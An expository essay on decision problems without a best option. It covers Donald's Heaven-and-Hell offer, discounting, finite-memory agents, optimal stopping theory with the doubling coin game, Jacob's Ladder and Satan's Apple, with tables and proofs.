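Donald's problem changes if he cares less about later days. Suppose each day counts for d times as much as the day before, where d is slightly less than 1. With d = 0.99, a day in Heaven tomorrow is worth 0.99 times as much as one today, and a day in Heaven 100 days from now is worth about 0.37 times as much.

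If he stays in Hell for n days, those days are worth −(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹), which equals −(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). His 2n days in Heaven begin n days from now and are worth dⁿ(1 − d²ⁿ)/(1 − d). Adding the two gives the value of leaving after n days:

V(n) = (−1 + 2dⁿ − d³ⁿ)/(1 − d)

If he never leaves, the total is −1/(1 − d), or −100 when d is 0.99.

| Days in Hell | Value without discounting | Value with d = 0.99 |
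|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.91 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.87 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.86 |
| 100 | 100 | −31.7 |
| for ever | no finite total | −100 |

The best plan is to leave after 20 days, which is worth about 8.9. Longer stays are worse because they delay all of Heaven, and a stay of 48 days or more is worse than refusing the first deal. So he only has to compare the finite number of stays shorter than 48 days, one of which must be best.

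Discounting works because it removes the discontinuity at infinity. As Donald's stay grows longer, its discounted value approaches −100, the value of never leaving, so a very long stay is almost as bad as an endless one. If d is 0.99, two plans that agree for the first thousand days differ in value today by less than a hundredth of a unit. Bounding utility does not remove the discontinuity. In Yudkowsky's offer, collecting after a thousand days is worth nearly 1, but never collecting is worth 0.

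The same method settles when to collect in Yudkowsky's offer, as a version of the devil's game shows. In Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil* (2003), the devil tosses a coin once if you play on the first day, twice if you play on the second, and so on, and a single head frees you. Your chances of escape are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, the same numbers as Yudkowsky's dollars. Agoraphilia's *The Devil in the Details* (2003) calculates that with a daily discount factor d you should play on the first day N for which

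0.5ᴺ < (1 − d)/(1 − 0.5d)

This is day 6 with d = 0.99, day 9 with d = 0.999 and day 13 with d = 0.9999. How bad Hell is doesn't change the answer, because it multiplies the value of escaping on every day by the same amount.

Donald's best departure date is much more sensitive to d. When d is close to 1, he should stay for about 0.203/(1 − d) days, and the plan is worth about 0.0887/(1 − d). That means staying about 203 days if d = 0.999, and about 2,027 days, or more than five years, if d = 0.9999. The best stay and its value both grow without limit as d approaches 1, and at d = 1 he has no best plan.

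Agoraphilia instead concludes that, without discounting, you should be indifferent between playing the devil's game on any day and never playing. Whenever you play, you have some chance of eternal torment, and any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. This conclusion is hard to believe, since playing on day 10 gives you a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of escape and never playing gives you none. More plausibly, the options do differ, and infinite totals fail to measure the difference.

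Even with discounting, Donald has a best plan only if the rewards don't grow too fast. If EverBetter Wine improves by the same amount every day and the daily discount factor d is 0.99, we should drink it after about a hundred days. If it improves by 2 per cent a day, each day's wait multiplies its discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, which is slightly more than 1, so there is still no best day to drink it. Discounting doesn't help in Vallentyne's game, because its numbers are stipulated to include any discounting already.

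Whether Donald keeps to his plan also depends on how he discounts. With a constant daily factor, he ranks the remaining departure dates in the same order every evening, so he will still want to leave on day 20 when it comes. People often discount differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* reports evidence that people and other animals may prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close. Someone who discounts this way might plan to spend 20 days in Hell but leave after three.

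None of this gives Donald a reason to discount. The factor d is supposed to describe how much he cares about later days, so he can't choose a value just because it makes his problem easier. If he cares as much about a day in Heaven a thousand years from now as about one next week, d is 1 and his original problem remains.

Risk can be a separate reason to stop waiting. *An optimal stopping paradox* describes a company whose value grows by a constant amount at each step but which may shut down at any time. The owner must decide when to sell. She has more to lose as the company grows, so the post is wrong to argue that she faces exactly the same problem at every moment and will therefore always wait if she waits at the start. Suppose the company gains $1 million a year and always has about a 10 per cent chance of closing within a year. At the start she has nothing to lose by waiting. After ten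 years the company is worth $10 million, and the expected loss from closure over the next year, about $1 million, cancels out that year's growth, so her best plan is to sell then.

The risk of closure has the same effect in this calculation as a discount factor. Landesman's trustee would also have a reason to pay out, since her fund could fail. Such a risk doesn't help Donald, because God guarantees his days in Heaven however long he waits.

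### Agents with finite memory

In a LessWrong post, *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* (2013), Stuart Armstrong takes Donald's preferences as given and considers what kind of agent he is. Suppose Donald is part of nature, so that his actions follow from his present state and the laws of physics, perhaps with some chance involved. If he has an hour to think before he answers God, he can consider only finitely many next actions. He might refuse the deal, accept today's offer and hope for the best, pick a number of days to endure, or put off the decision for another hour.

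Whichever option Donald chooses, the laws determine his future or at least its probabilities, so each option has an expected utility. If he knows that he has no self-discipline, he can work out that anything but an immediate refusal will keep him in Hell for ever. If he knows that he keeps his resolutions, picking a large number of days is worth roughly that number. He is comparing finitely many options, so one of them must be best.

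Armstrong then extends the argument from the next hour to whole policies, which are complete ways of responding to God's offers. An agent of limited size can carry out only some policies, and if there are finitely many of these, one must be best.

A deterministic machine with ten bits of memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible internal states. If it receives the same input every evening, then once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever and never leave. It must therefore leave within 1,024 days or not at all, and its best policy is to count the days and leave on day 1,024. With unlimited paper for its calculations, it could stay longer and still leave, but there are only finitely many programs of a given length, so there is a longest run among those that eventually stop. The length of that run is called a Busy Beaver number. These numbers grow faster than any function a computer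 can calculate, and no general procedure can find them all.

So a best policy can exist even if the agent cannot identify it. Armstrong accepts this and says his analysis doesn't settle what to do. He advises agents to estimate the largest number they can compute and store, then spend that many days in Hell. He also accepts that a being with unlimited computing power would have no best policy.

Whether adding randomness makes a difference depends on the kind of randomness, though Armstrong thinks it makes none. Suppose the ten-bit machine can toss one fair coin each evening. It could stay until it has seen 1,024 heads in a row, which takes 2¹⁰²⁵ − 2 days on average, a number with 309 digits. That is far longer than it could stay by counting, but only finitely many policies combine ten bits of memory with a fair coin, so one of them is still best.

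A machine that could set the coin's bias to any value would not need any memory. If it left each evening with probability p, it would stay 1/p days on average, so the policy would be worth 1/p units. A one-in-a-million chance of leaving, for example, is worth a million units. Lowering p always raises the policy's value as long as p stays above zero, but at zero the machine would stay in Hell for ever. No value of p is therefore best, so finite size does not guarantee a best policy. Armstrong's argument also needs a limit on how finely the agent can control its chances, which real devices presumably have.

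One policy Armstrong suggests is to accept every deal and rely on giving God the wrong answer by accident. Suppose that each evening Donald has an independent one-in-a-million chance of saying no by mistake, and cannot change this. If he always tries to accept, he will eventually leave with probability one, after about a million days on average. This is then his best policy, and he follows it by taking the better deal each evening.

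Armstrong also mentions a difficulty with letting the agent put off the decision. If Donald thinks for a second at a time, "think some more" will nearly always look like the best option. He could spend eternity thinking, accepting another deal each evening. To avoid this, he must correctly predict that he will keep putting off the decision, which lets him see that thinking more is a disaster. The argument therefore assumes both that he has finitely many options and that he can predict his own behaviour.

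In the comments, one reader suggested that an agent playing the game of naming a number could get round the limits by drawing the number from a lottery with an infinite expected value, as the niece considered doing. Armstrong at first doubted that a bounded agent could do this, but he thought the procedure sound after the reader explained how to do it by tossing coins. It needs an unlimited supply of paper. Armstrong also pointed out that the agent would still have no best option, because adding 1 to the result gives a better lottery.

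Another reader objected that utility can't be maximised where there is no maximum, and that appealing to limited storage or computing power avoids the real problem. The reader is right that for any agent, we can describe another that would do better, but this doesn't refute Armstrong, because Donald gains nothing from another agent's ability to count higher. The objection is stronger if we ask what an ideally rational agent should do, because decision theorists usually set aside limits on memory and calculation when they ask that question.

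### Choosing whole plans

Pollock also considered agents with limited powers, but drew a different lesson. In *Against Optimality*, he argues that agents should choose plans rather than single acts, and should not expect to find a best plan.

He illustrates the need for plans with a robot that must transport a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Of the single trips, carrying both metals at once may have the highest expected value, even though it could damage the truck's springs. If there is time for two trips, carrying the gold on one and the silver on the other may be better. A robot that compares only single trips will miss this option, because its value comes from the two trips together.

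Pollock argues that an agent can't just apply the old rule to plans and choose one that no competing plan beats, because most plans can be extended. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Going to the first office is better than going to the second. But going to the second and then recharging the battery may be better than only going to the first, and going to the first and then recharging is better still. Pollock concludes that some competing plan will almost always have a higher expected value, so an agent that could rationally adopt only an unbeaten plan would hardly ever be able to adopt one.

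An agent could avoid this by comparing plans for the rest of its existence, since there would be nothing left to add. Pollock accepts that such plans can be compared, but says that no real agent could construct one. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations. Pollock's point doesn't contradict Armstrong's argument, because a limited agent may have a best policy but no practical way to find it.

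Pollock's alternative is "locally global planning". The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan, and asks whether adding a new plan would raise the master plan's expected value. Expected value still determines which of two master plans is better, but the agent no longer has to find one that is best.

This works well for the office robot, which can deliver the document now and think about the battery afterwards, but less well for Donald. By judging whole plans, he can see that never leaving is the worst thing he can do. However, a master plan on which he leaves after eleven days is better than one on which he leaves after ten, and he can make a similar improvement every evening. The robot's improvements add something after the delivery, whereas each of Donald's delays his departure, so he will never leave if he adopts every improvement he finds.

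Vallentyne considers whether settling for enough would help in his own game. His entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that it matters what the agent applies the standard to. Suppose n units of value are enough. Once she can produce n units, she may stop, but she may also postpone, because that keeps larger amounts within reach. If she judges each act separately, she can postpone forever without doing anything impermissible.

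Vallentyne's solution is to apply the standard to whole strategies. Every strategy that eventually produces at least n units is acceptable, and the strategy of always postponing is not. He thinks this is probably the only solution, but he recognises the drawback that an act's permissibility then depends on the strategy it belongs to. Someone who thinks that only an act's own consequences matter will want a reason for this.

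Landesman's trustee could use this method by deciding in advance how much relief would be enough and ending the trust when the fund can pay for it. But she can still expect to provide more relief then by waiting another year, and a strategy that ends the trust a year later will also be acceptable. She will pay out only if she sticks to her original strategy, even though she could switch to a better one.

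## Doubling the prize after each head: when to stop a favourable gamble

God guarantees Donald his days in Heaven, so he takes no chances by waiting. In many other decisions about when to stop, each delay is a gamble. Statisticians study these decisions in optimal stopping theory. Thomas Ferguson's lecture notes, *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, trace the theory to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on when to stop collecting data and choose between hypotheses. In a stopping problem, a player watches a series of random events, and after each one she can stop and take a known reward or continue. The problem must also specify a reward for never stopping.

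In one standard example, a player tosses a fair coin. After n heads in a row, she can stop and take 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1) units of utility, or toss again. The first tail ends the game and leaves her with nothing, and she also gets nothing if she never stops. So she only has to choose how many heads to wait for. The probability of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so a plan to stop after n heads has an expected utility of n/(n + 1).

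| Heads so far | Prize for stopping now | Expected value of tossing once more, then stopping | Value at the start of a plan to stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 930.9 | 938.7 | 10/11 |

Waiting for one more head always makes the plan better, and the plans' values have a supremum of 1 that no plan attains. Choosing the stopping point at random doesn't help, for the same reason as in the game of naming a number below 100. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) divides the standard stopping problem into two tasks, computing the supremum and finding a stopping rule that attains it. Only the first task can be done in the coin game.

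During play, another toss always looks worthwhile. After three heads the player can take 6 units. One more toss gives her an even chance of 12.8 units, for an expected value of 6.4. After n heads, one more toss raises the expected value from 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1) to 2ⁿ × (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the same comparison favours tossing at every step. But if she always tosses, a tail eventually comes up with probability one and she gets nothing.

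Ferguson's notes also describe a burglar who accumulates his takings until he retires, but loses everything if the police catch him first. Like the owner of the growing company in the previous section, he should stop once he has so much to lose that the expected loss from continuing cancels out the expected gain. The coin player never reaches that point, because the amount she can win grows along with the amount she can lose.

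### A near-best plan that stops being near-best

Unlike Donald, the coin player has near-best plans. Waiting for 99 heads has an expected value of 0.99 units, a hundredth below the supremum. But this plan is near-best only at the start. If she does get 99 heads, the prize is 0.99 × 2⁹⁹ units, and waiting for more heads can bring her expected value as close to 2⁹⁹ as she likes. Stopping at that point gives up about 6 × 10²⁷ units.

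So it matters whether she sets her tolerance as a fixed amount or as a percentage. After n heads, stopping falls short of the new supremum by 2ⁿ/(n + 1) units, which is never less than 1. If she is willing to give up a hundredth of a unit and reapplies this limit after each toss, she will never stop. If she is willing to give up 1 per cent of what she could still expect, she will stop after 99 heads, as she planned.

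The probability of 99 heads in a row is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so someone who waits for 99 heads will almost certainly leave with nothing, just like someone who never stops. Yet waiting for 99 heads is worth 0.99 and never stopping is worth 0. The whole difference comes from a prize that she has practically no chance of winning. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to doubt that a prize could ever be worth that much to her.

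### Capping the number of tosses

If the player can toss at most N times, she has a best plan, and she can find it by backward induction, which means working back from the last decision. With a cap of four, she should toss after three heads, because tossing is worth 6.4 units on average and stopping gives her 6. After two heads, continuing to the cap gives her a one-in-four chance of 12.8 units, which is worth 3.2, so she should toss rather than take 2.67. The same is true after one head and at the start. As *An unexpected connection between branching processes and optimal stopping* notes, backward induction finds an optimal rule for every problem with a finite horizon. In the coin game, the best plan for any N is to stop only at the cap, and it is worth N/(N + 1).

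As the cap rises, these best plans converge on never stopping, because under the best plan the player tosses at any given step once the cap is above that step. The values of the best plans rise through 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 towards 1, but never stopping is worth 0, so the value is discontinuous at infinity.

Raising the cap by one halves the player's chance of winning but slightly more than doubles the prize, so the expected value rises a little. With a cap of N, all of this value comes from a run of N heads. Without a cap, it would have to come from an endless run of heads, which has probability zero and wins the player nothing.

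Suppose the first tail comes on the fifth toss. The best plan then pays off if the cap is four or less and pays nothing if the cap is five or more. With probability one, a tail eventually comes up, so the best plan's payoff is zero for every high enough cap. The payoffs therefore converge to 0 as the cap rises, while their expected values converge to 1. The expected value is an average over all possible series of tosses, and it can stay close to 1 because the few series that still pay off pay more and more.

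Many infinite problems do have a best plan. *Infinite horizon stopping problems with (nearly) total reward criteria* (2014) analyses problems in which the optimal stopping time is the limit of the optimal times for finite horizons.

The failure also affects a popular shortcut, which is to stop as soon as the current reward is at least as large as the expected reward from continuing for one step and then stopping. In *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, Chow and Robbins (1961) identified a class of problems, the "monotone case", in which this rule is often optimal. In these problems, once the rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later step, whatever happened in between. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Ferguson's notes, proves that the rule is always optimal in a monotone problem with a finite horizon, such as the capped coin game. Without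 a cap, the rule can be, in the chapter's words, "the worst of all stopping rules", because the player continues for ever and receives nothing.

In a related result, Ferguson states that if an optimal rule exists and looking one step ahead favours continuing, then continuing is optimal. The coin game has no optimal rule. Tossing once more is always better than stopping, so a best plan would have to continue after every head, but a plan that never stops is the worst plan. We can therefore use the better act at each step to find the best plan only if we already know that a best plan exists.

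Even when a best plan exists, it can differ from the best plan under any cap on the number of decisions. In a version of one of Ferguson's counterexamples, a debtor owes 0.9 units and can either pay or toss a coin. On heads she can leave owing nothing. On tails the debt grows to 1.9, then to 3.9, then to 7.9 and so on. Tossing once and then paying costs her 0.95 on average, which is worse than paying at once, and the same is true after each tail. With any cap on the number of tosses, paying at once is the best plan, because tossing up to the cap leaves a small chance of an enormous debt. Without a cap, the best plan is to toss until she gets heads, because with probability one she will eventually get it and pay nothing.

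### Two conditions for a best plan

Optimal stopping theory has a general theorem about when a best plan exists. Chow, Robbins and David Siegmund's *Great Expectations* (1971) is the classic account of the theory. Derbazi (2024), in *On a connection between total positivity and Bernoulli stopping problems*, states the theorem's two conditions in their usual form. Let Yₙ be the reward for stopping at step n, and Y∞ the reward for never stopping. An optimal stopping rule exists if

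1. the expected value of the largest reward is finite: E[sup Yₙ] < ∞
2. with probability one, the reward for never stopping is at least the upper limit of the other rewards: lim sup Yₙ ≤ Y∞

The largest reward in the first condition is the one the player would pick after seeing the whole series of events. The upper limit in the second is the highest value that the rewards keep coming arbitrarily close to, however late you look. If the rewards approach a limit, the upper limit is that limit. So the second condition rules out a sudden drop at infinity in any particular series of events. When both conditions hold, the player should stop as soon as her current reward is at least as large as the best expected reward from continuing. For some problems, this means never stopping.

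The coin game fails the first condition. The probability of exactly k heads before the first tail is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, and with hindsight the player would then have stopped at the last head, for 2ᵏ × k/(k + 1). The expected value of the largest reward is therefore

0 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 3/8 + 2/5 + …

The terms rise towards 1/2, so the sum is infinite. Someone who knew in advance when the tail would come could therefore get an infinite expected prize, although every plan available to the player is worth less than 1. The game meets the second condition because a tail comes up with probability one, every reward after it is zero, and never stopping also gives a reward of zero.

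Now suppose there is no coin, and at step n the player can either take n/(n + 1) units or wait. Never stopping still gives nothing. This is essentially Yudkowsky's offer from the previous section with slightly different numbers. No reward exceeds 1, so the game meets the first condition. It fails the second because the rewards rise towards 1 but never stopping gives 0. At the start, the two games look the same to someone choosing a plan, because in both, stopping at step n is worth n/(n + 1) and never stopping is worth 0.

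One of Ferguson's proofs, for monotone problems, shows what each condition contributes. The first condition ensures that the expected value of the payoff the capped plans settle on is no lower than the limit of those plans' expected values. The second ensures that the value of the plan they converge on, which in these games is never stopping, is no lower than the expected value of that payoff.

| Game | Limit of the expected values | Expected value of the limiting payoff | Value of never stopping |
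|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure reward, nothing for never stopping | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sure reward, 1 for never stopping | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last game meets both conditions, and its best plan is never to stop.

A ceiling on utility gives the coin game a best plan, but it doesn't help with the game with sure rewards, where utility already has a ceiling. If no prize can be worth more than some fixed amount M, then a plan to stop after n heads is worth at most M/2ⁿ. Long waits and never stopping are then worth almost nothing, so one of the shorter waits must be best. For example, the formula 1 − 1/2ᵘ turns the prizes for one, two and three heads from 1, 2.67 and 6 into about 0.5, 0.84 and 0.98. Waiting for one head is then worth 0.25, waiting for two is worth 0.21, and longer waits are worth still less, so the player should stop after the first head.

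Donald's original problem fails both conditions because his rewards grow without limit and never leaving is infinitely bad. If he discounts the future at a constant daily rate, the problem meets both conditions, so he has a best departure date.

Selling a house is a more ordinary case. Suppose one offer arrives each day, every amount up to $1 million is equally likely, and each day of waiting costs $20,000. A formula in *Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter of Ferguson's notes, implies that the owner should accept the first offer of at least $800,000. If she turns down exactly $800,000, she has a one-in-five chance of a better offer the next day, which would be $100,000 higher on average. The expected improvement is $20,000, the same as the cost of waiting.

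She has a best plan because waiting has a cost. If waiting were free, she could hold out for $900,000, $990,000 or any other amount below $1 million and eventually get it. The supremum would be $1 million, but no rule would reach it, because an offer of exactly that amount has probability zero. *An unexpected connection between branching processes and optimal stopping* states the general result for repeated independent offers from the same distribution.

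The two conditions are sufficient for a best plan but not necessary. If the prize after n heads were 2ⁿ, every plan that stops would be worth 1 and so would be best, even though the expected value of the largest prize would still be infinite. In *Existence of Optimal Stopping Rules for Rewards Related to $S_n/n$*, Siegmund, Simons and Feder say it is customary to check a version of the first condition, but they find it easier to prove directly that their problems have optimal rules.

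Ferguson reports a similar result by Robbins for the house sale. It holds even when very large offers are common enough to make the expected largest reward infinite, but Robbins had to exclude rules whose expected loss is infinite. Some of these rules also have an infinite expected gain, so their expected value is undefined and it is unclear how to compare them with a finite sum of money. Ferguson prefers to keep Robbins's exclusion and avoid the question.

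The first condition also matters to a player who would settle for a near-best plan. Chow and Robbins give a result of J. L. Snell's, stated for costs, which guarantees a near-best rule under a condition of this kind. For rewards, the rule is to choose a margin and stop as soon as the current reward is within that margin of the best expected reward from continuing. This rule works for the sure rewards. In the coin game, any margin below one unit keeps the player tossing until she gets a tail, for the reason given earlier, so she can't find a near-best plan this way, although such plans exist.

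### Jacob's Ladder

The coin player who never stops can defend herself by saying that she chose the act with the higher expected utility every time. In 2016 the philosopher Martin Peterson used a similar case, Jacob's Ladder, to give a pragmatic argument against expected-utility maximisation. Pragmatic arguments are meant to discredit a way of choosing by showing that people who choose that way bring losses on themselves. Jacob is offered an endless series of bets on coin tosses. Each bet looks favourable, and the offers end if he refuses one. If he accepts them all, he will lose his stake with probability one.

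Philosophers have traditionally used pragmatic arguments to support decision theory, and Peterson thought the case gave us reason to reconsider how much such arguments prove. He didn't conclude that we should give up maximising expected utility, but others might keep their faith in pragmatic arguments and reject the theory.

Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory, the version of expected-utility maximisation that judges an act by what it would bring about. He argues that a pragmatic argument succeeds only if the agent could foresee the loss and avoid it, and no chance of a gain made up for it. If Jacob is certain that he will accept every later bet, he can see that he will lose his stake by accepting this one. Refusing then has the higher expected utility, so by the theory he should stop. If he isn't certain, he doesn't foresee the loss, because he doesn't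 know how he will choose later, and rational people can do badly when they are ignorant of something important.

Jacob might instead treat his later choices as chance events and have accurate beliefs about their probabilities. Bales replies that Jacob would then have some chance of stopping while he is ahead, and that this chance could justify the risk.

The coin game shows how large that chance has to be. After three heads the player can take 6 units, and if she continues, no plan is worth more than 8. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she would never stop, however many heads she got. Tossing is then worth less than 4, so she should stop. She should toss again only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that she would eventually stop. After 99 heads she must be more than 99 per cent confident. This strengthens Bales's reply, because a slight doubt about whether she will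 go on for ever is not enough to make tossing rational. A player who would never stop can keep tossing rationally only if she is increasingly confident, and mistaken each time, that she will stop.

Jacob's beliefs may also change as he deliberates. If he starts certain that he will accept every bet, he will work out that he should refuse this one. He may then expect to reason the same way later, which would make him less certain of accepting every bet and make this one look attractive again. Bales considers a theory by Brian Skyrms in which an agent keeps revising his beliefs and expected utilities until they stop changing. Whatever beliefs Jacob ends up with, he is either certain that he will accept all the later bets or not, and the reply covers both cases. Beliefs he has abandoned make no difference, because the loss must be foreseeable from the beliefs he acts on.

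None of this settles when Jacob should stop. Bales suggests that from Jacob's own point of view there is arguably no best series of bets. If so, he could have done better whatever he did, and a critic who faults him merely for missing a better series would have to fault every choice open to him. But a critic could still object to never stopping, which in the coin game is worse than every plan that stops after at least one head. The lack of a best plan does not excuse choosing never to stop.

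## Satan's Apple chosen all at once: why each piece seems worth taking

For Donald and the coin player, continuing doesn't dominate stopping, because continuing is the wrong choice for someone who would never stop. Arntzenius and colleagues, by contrast, devised a puzzle, Satan's Apple, in which each act that contributes to the disaster is better than its alternative whatever else the agent does.

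Satan has cut a delicious apple into infinitely many pieces and numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may take any pieces she likes, and she eats whatever she takes. Taking finitely many carries no penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Staying in the Garden is her first priority, and eating as much apple as possible is her second. Suppose she chooses all her pieces at once, so she doesn't have to consider how each decision affects later ones.

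Suppose piece n is worth 1/2ⁿ units of utility and expulsion from the Garden reduces utility by 1,000. The whole apple is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 unit, so no amount of apple makes up for expulsion.

| Pieces taken | Value of the apple | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| piece 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| pieces 1 to 10 | 1023/1024 | 0 | 1023/1024 |
| every piece | 1 | 1,000 | −999 |
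| every odd-numbered piece | 2/3 | 1,000 | about −999.33 |
| every piece except piece 1 | 1/2 | 1,000 | −999.5 |

No plan is best. A plan to take infinitely many pieces is worth at most −999, so taking nothing beats it. A plan to take finitely many leaves out some piece, and adding that piece improves the plan. The supremum is 1, and no plan reaches it. Unbounded utility doesn't explain the missing maximum, since Eve's utility always lies between −1,000 and 1, and neither does a long series of decisions, since she makes only one choice.

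She has no worst plan either. If she takes every piece from number n onwards, she gets 2/2ⁿ − 1,000, which falls towards −1,000 as n grows but never reaches it. Taking the whole apple is therefore a terrible plan, but skipping the first few pieces and taking all the rest is slightly worse, because she still loses the Garden and gets less apple.

### Satan's argument

Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 as well gives her more apple, and she still stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she must leave whether or not she takes piece 1, so she might as well have the extra apple. She does better to take piece 1 in both cases, so Satan concludes that she should take it. He repeats the argument for every other piece, and Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

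Satan is right that taking any given piece is better than refusing it, whatever else Eve takes. Piece n adds exactly 1/2ⁿ, because one more piece never turns a finite collection into an infinite one. Eve loses the Garden if she takes them all, even though no single piece makes the difference. If Satan instead cut the apple into 100 pieces and Eve had to leave for taking more than ten, taking piece 1 would not be dominant, because she might also take exactly ten others, and piece 1 would then put her over the limit.

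Satan's argument about single pieces works only if Eve is penalised for taking any infinite collection of pieces. In some simplified versions, including the one Rubio uses, she must leave the Garden only if she eats the whole apple. If she could still pick any pieces she liked, taking piece 1 would no longer be dominant. She could take every other piece, get half a unit and stay in the Garden, and adding piece 1 would then bring the penalty of 1,000.

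### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that taking piece 1 dominates refusing it, but deny that Eve must therefore choose a plan that includes it. The inference seems plausible because it works in finite cases, such as the party outfit that must include the green pants. But the proof in that case assumes that there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best plan. If she had one, it would include piece 1, since adding the piece improves any plan that leaves it out. Because she has none, "every best plan includes piece 1" is only vacuously true, as is "every best plan leaves out piece 1", so she can't use it to decide what to take.

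The proof also shows why her menu has no best plan. A best plan would have to include every piece, but the only plan that does is worse than taking nothing. The same holds for any case in which each decision has a dominant act but doing all the dominant acts is not best. Adding a best plan to such a case would mean that at least one of those acts was no longer dominant.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from this that "in infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options." If it did, Eve would have to take every piece, although she has many better plans, including taking nothing. She should compare complete plans instead, but whichever one she picks, another will be better, as in the game of naming a number below 100.

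Satan might try a more cautious rule. Rubio reports that Bartha, Barker and Hájek consider one that forbids an act when some plan without it is better than every plan with it. If Eve refuses piece 3, she gets less than 7/8 of a unit whatever else she does, but she could get 7/8 by taking only pieces 1, 2 and 3. The rule therefore forbids refusing piece 3. Likewise, taking only the first n pieces is better than every plan that leaves out piece n, so the rule forbids refusing any piece, and Eve's only remaining option is to take the whole apple.

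Part of Satan's reasoning still holds if Eve wants a near-best plan. Any plan that leaves out piece n falls short of the supremum by at least 1/2ⁿ, because adding the piece would gain her that much. To come within a thousandth of a unit of the supremum, she must take each of the first nine pieces, since even the ninth is worth 1/512. No single later piece is required, because each is worth less than a thousandth. A smaller tolerance makes the list of required pieces longer, but the list is always finite, so she can take everything on it and stay in the Garden.

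### Favourable deals and unfavourable packages

Each piece of apple is a deal that Eve can accept or refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues use her case to argue against what they call the Deal Agglomeration Principle. According to this principle, someone who judges each deal in a package favourable on its own is committed to judging the whole package favourable.

Arntzenius and colleagues count a deal as favourable on its own only if accepting it is better whatever other deals the agent accepts. Either of two painkillers might help a patient who takes nothing else, while the two together would poison him. This is not a counterexample, because taking one painkiller is worse for him if he also takes the other.

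With this definition, the principle holds for finite packages. The agent can start with nothing and add the deals one at a time until she has the whole package. Each addition makes her better off, so the package is better than nothing. An infinite package has no last addition. Eve can show in this way that the first million pieces are better than none, but she never reaches the package of all the pieces. The utility of that package depends on Satan's penalty, which none of the additions triggers.

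Taking every piece can turn out badly even when Eve wants nothing for herself. In Rubio's moral version, Satan frees one person from unjust damnation for each piece she takes, but frees nobody if she takes them all. A plan that saves eleven people is better than one that saves ten, and each further piece saves one more, but the plan that these improvements approach is to take every piece.

### Whether the puzzle is badly posed

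John Q's (2004) blog post *Paradoxes and infinity*, which criticises Arntzenius and colleagues, proposes a test for puzzles of this kind. If a result holds for every finite number but reverses in the infinite case, the problem is posed incorrectly. People are finite creatures in a finite universe, he argues, so we use infinite sets only because they are more convenient than very large finite ones. Satan's Apple fails this test because, if there is no penalty for taking finitely many pieces, taking them all is best for any apple with a finite number of pieces.

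A commenter on the post, Anarch, replies that some of the paradoxes need only a quantity that can take arbitrarily large finite values. This is true of the missing maximum, since Eve would still have no best plan if Satan let her take any finite number of pieces but not infinitely many. Her expulsion, however, requires a plan that takes infinitely many pieces.

Another commenter, Bill Carone, recommends treating every infinity as the limit of finite problems and stating exactly how the finite problems grow. Eve's choice has more than one finite version. If there are N pieces and no penalty, she should take them all. If she is penalised for taking more than K of the N pieces, she should take the K largest. Neither problem is puzzling, but Satan's argument combines features of both. Taking each piece is dominant, as in the first problem, yet taking them all is disastrous, as in the second.

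Carone's method doesn't settle whether dominance reasoning is valid, though it is good advice for modelling real decisions, and no real apple has infinitely many pieces. Someone who accepts every step of the argument for a finite apple still needs to know which step depends on the apple being finite. It is the step that assumes a best plan exists. Arntzenius and colleagues regard banning infinite problems as a last resort, partly because a ban wouldn't explain what the puzzles have in common.

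### Improvements that lead back to the start

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek diagnose the trouble by looking at how a sequence of plans converges: take piece 1 only, take pieces 1 and 2, take pieces 1 to 3, and so on. These plans converge on the plan to take every piece, in the sense that for any piece, all the plans from some point on include it. Each plan in the sequence is better than the one before, but taking every piece is worse than all of them.

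Write A for taking every piece, Aₙ for taking the first n pieces, and < for "is worse than". Then

A < A₁ < A₂ < A₃ < … → A

where the arrow means that the plans converge on A. Bartha and colleagues call a ranking with this pattern transfinitely intransitive. In Eve's case, A is worth −999, and the other plans are worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.

They prove that this pattern requires utility to be discontinuous. Utility is continuous if, whenever a sequence of plans converges on a plan, their utilities converge on that plan's utility. In the pattern above, every plan from A₁ onwards is worth at least as much as A₁, which is worth more than A, so their utilities cannot converge on A's. For Eve, they converge on 1, while the utility of A is −999.

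A discontinuity alone doesn't produce the pattern. If every piece after the tenth were worthless to Eve, her utility would still drop by 1,000 when she took infinitely many pieces, but taking the first ten would be best, so she couldn't keep improving her plan. Bartha and colleagues give a partial converse for utilities that approach a limit around every plan. The ranking is then transfinitely intransitive exactly when some plan is worth less than the limit around it and other plans arbitrarily close to it are also worth less than that limit.

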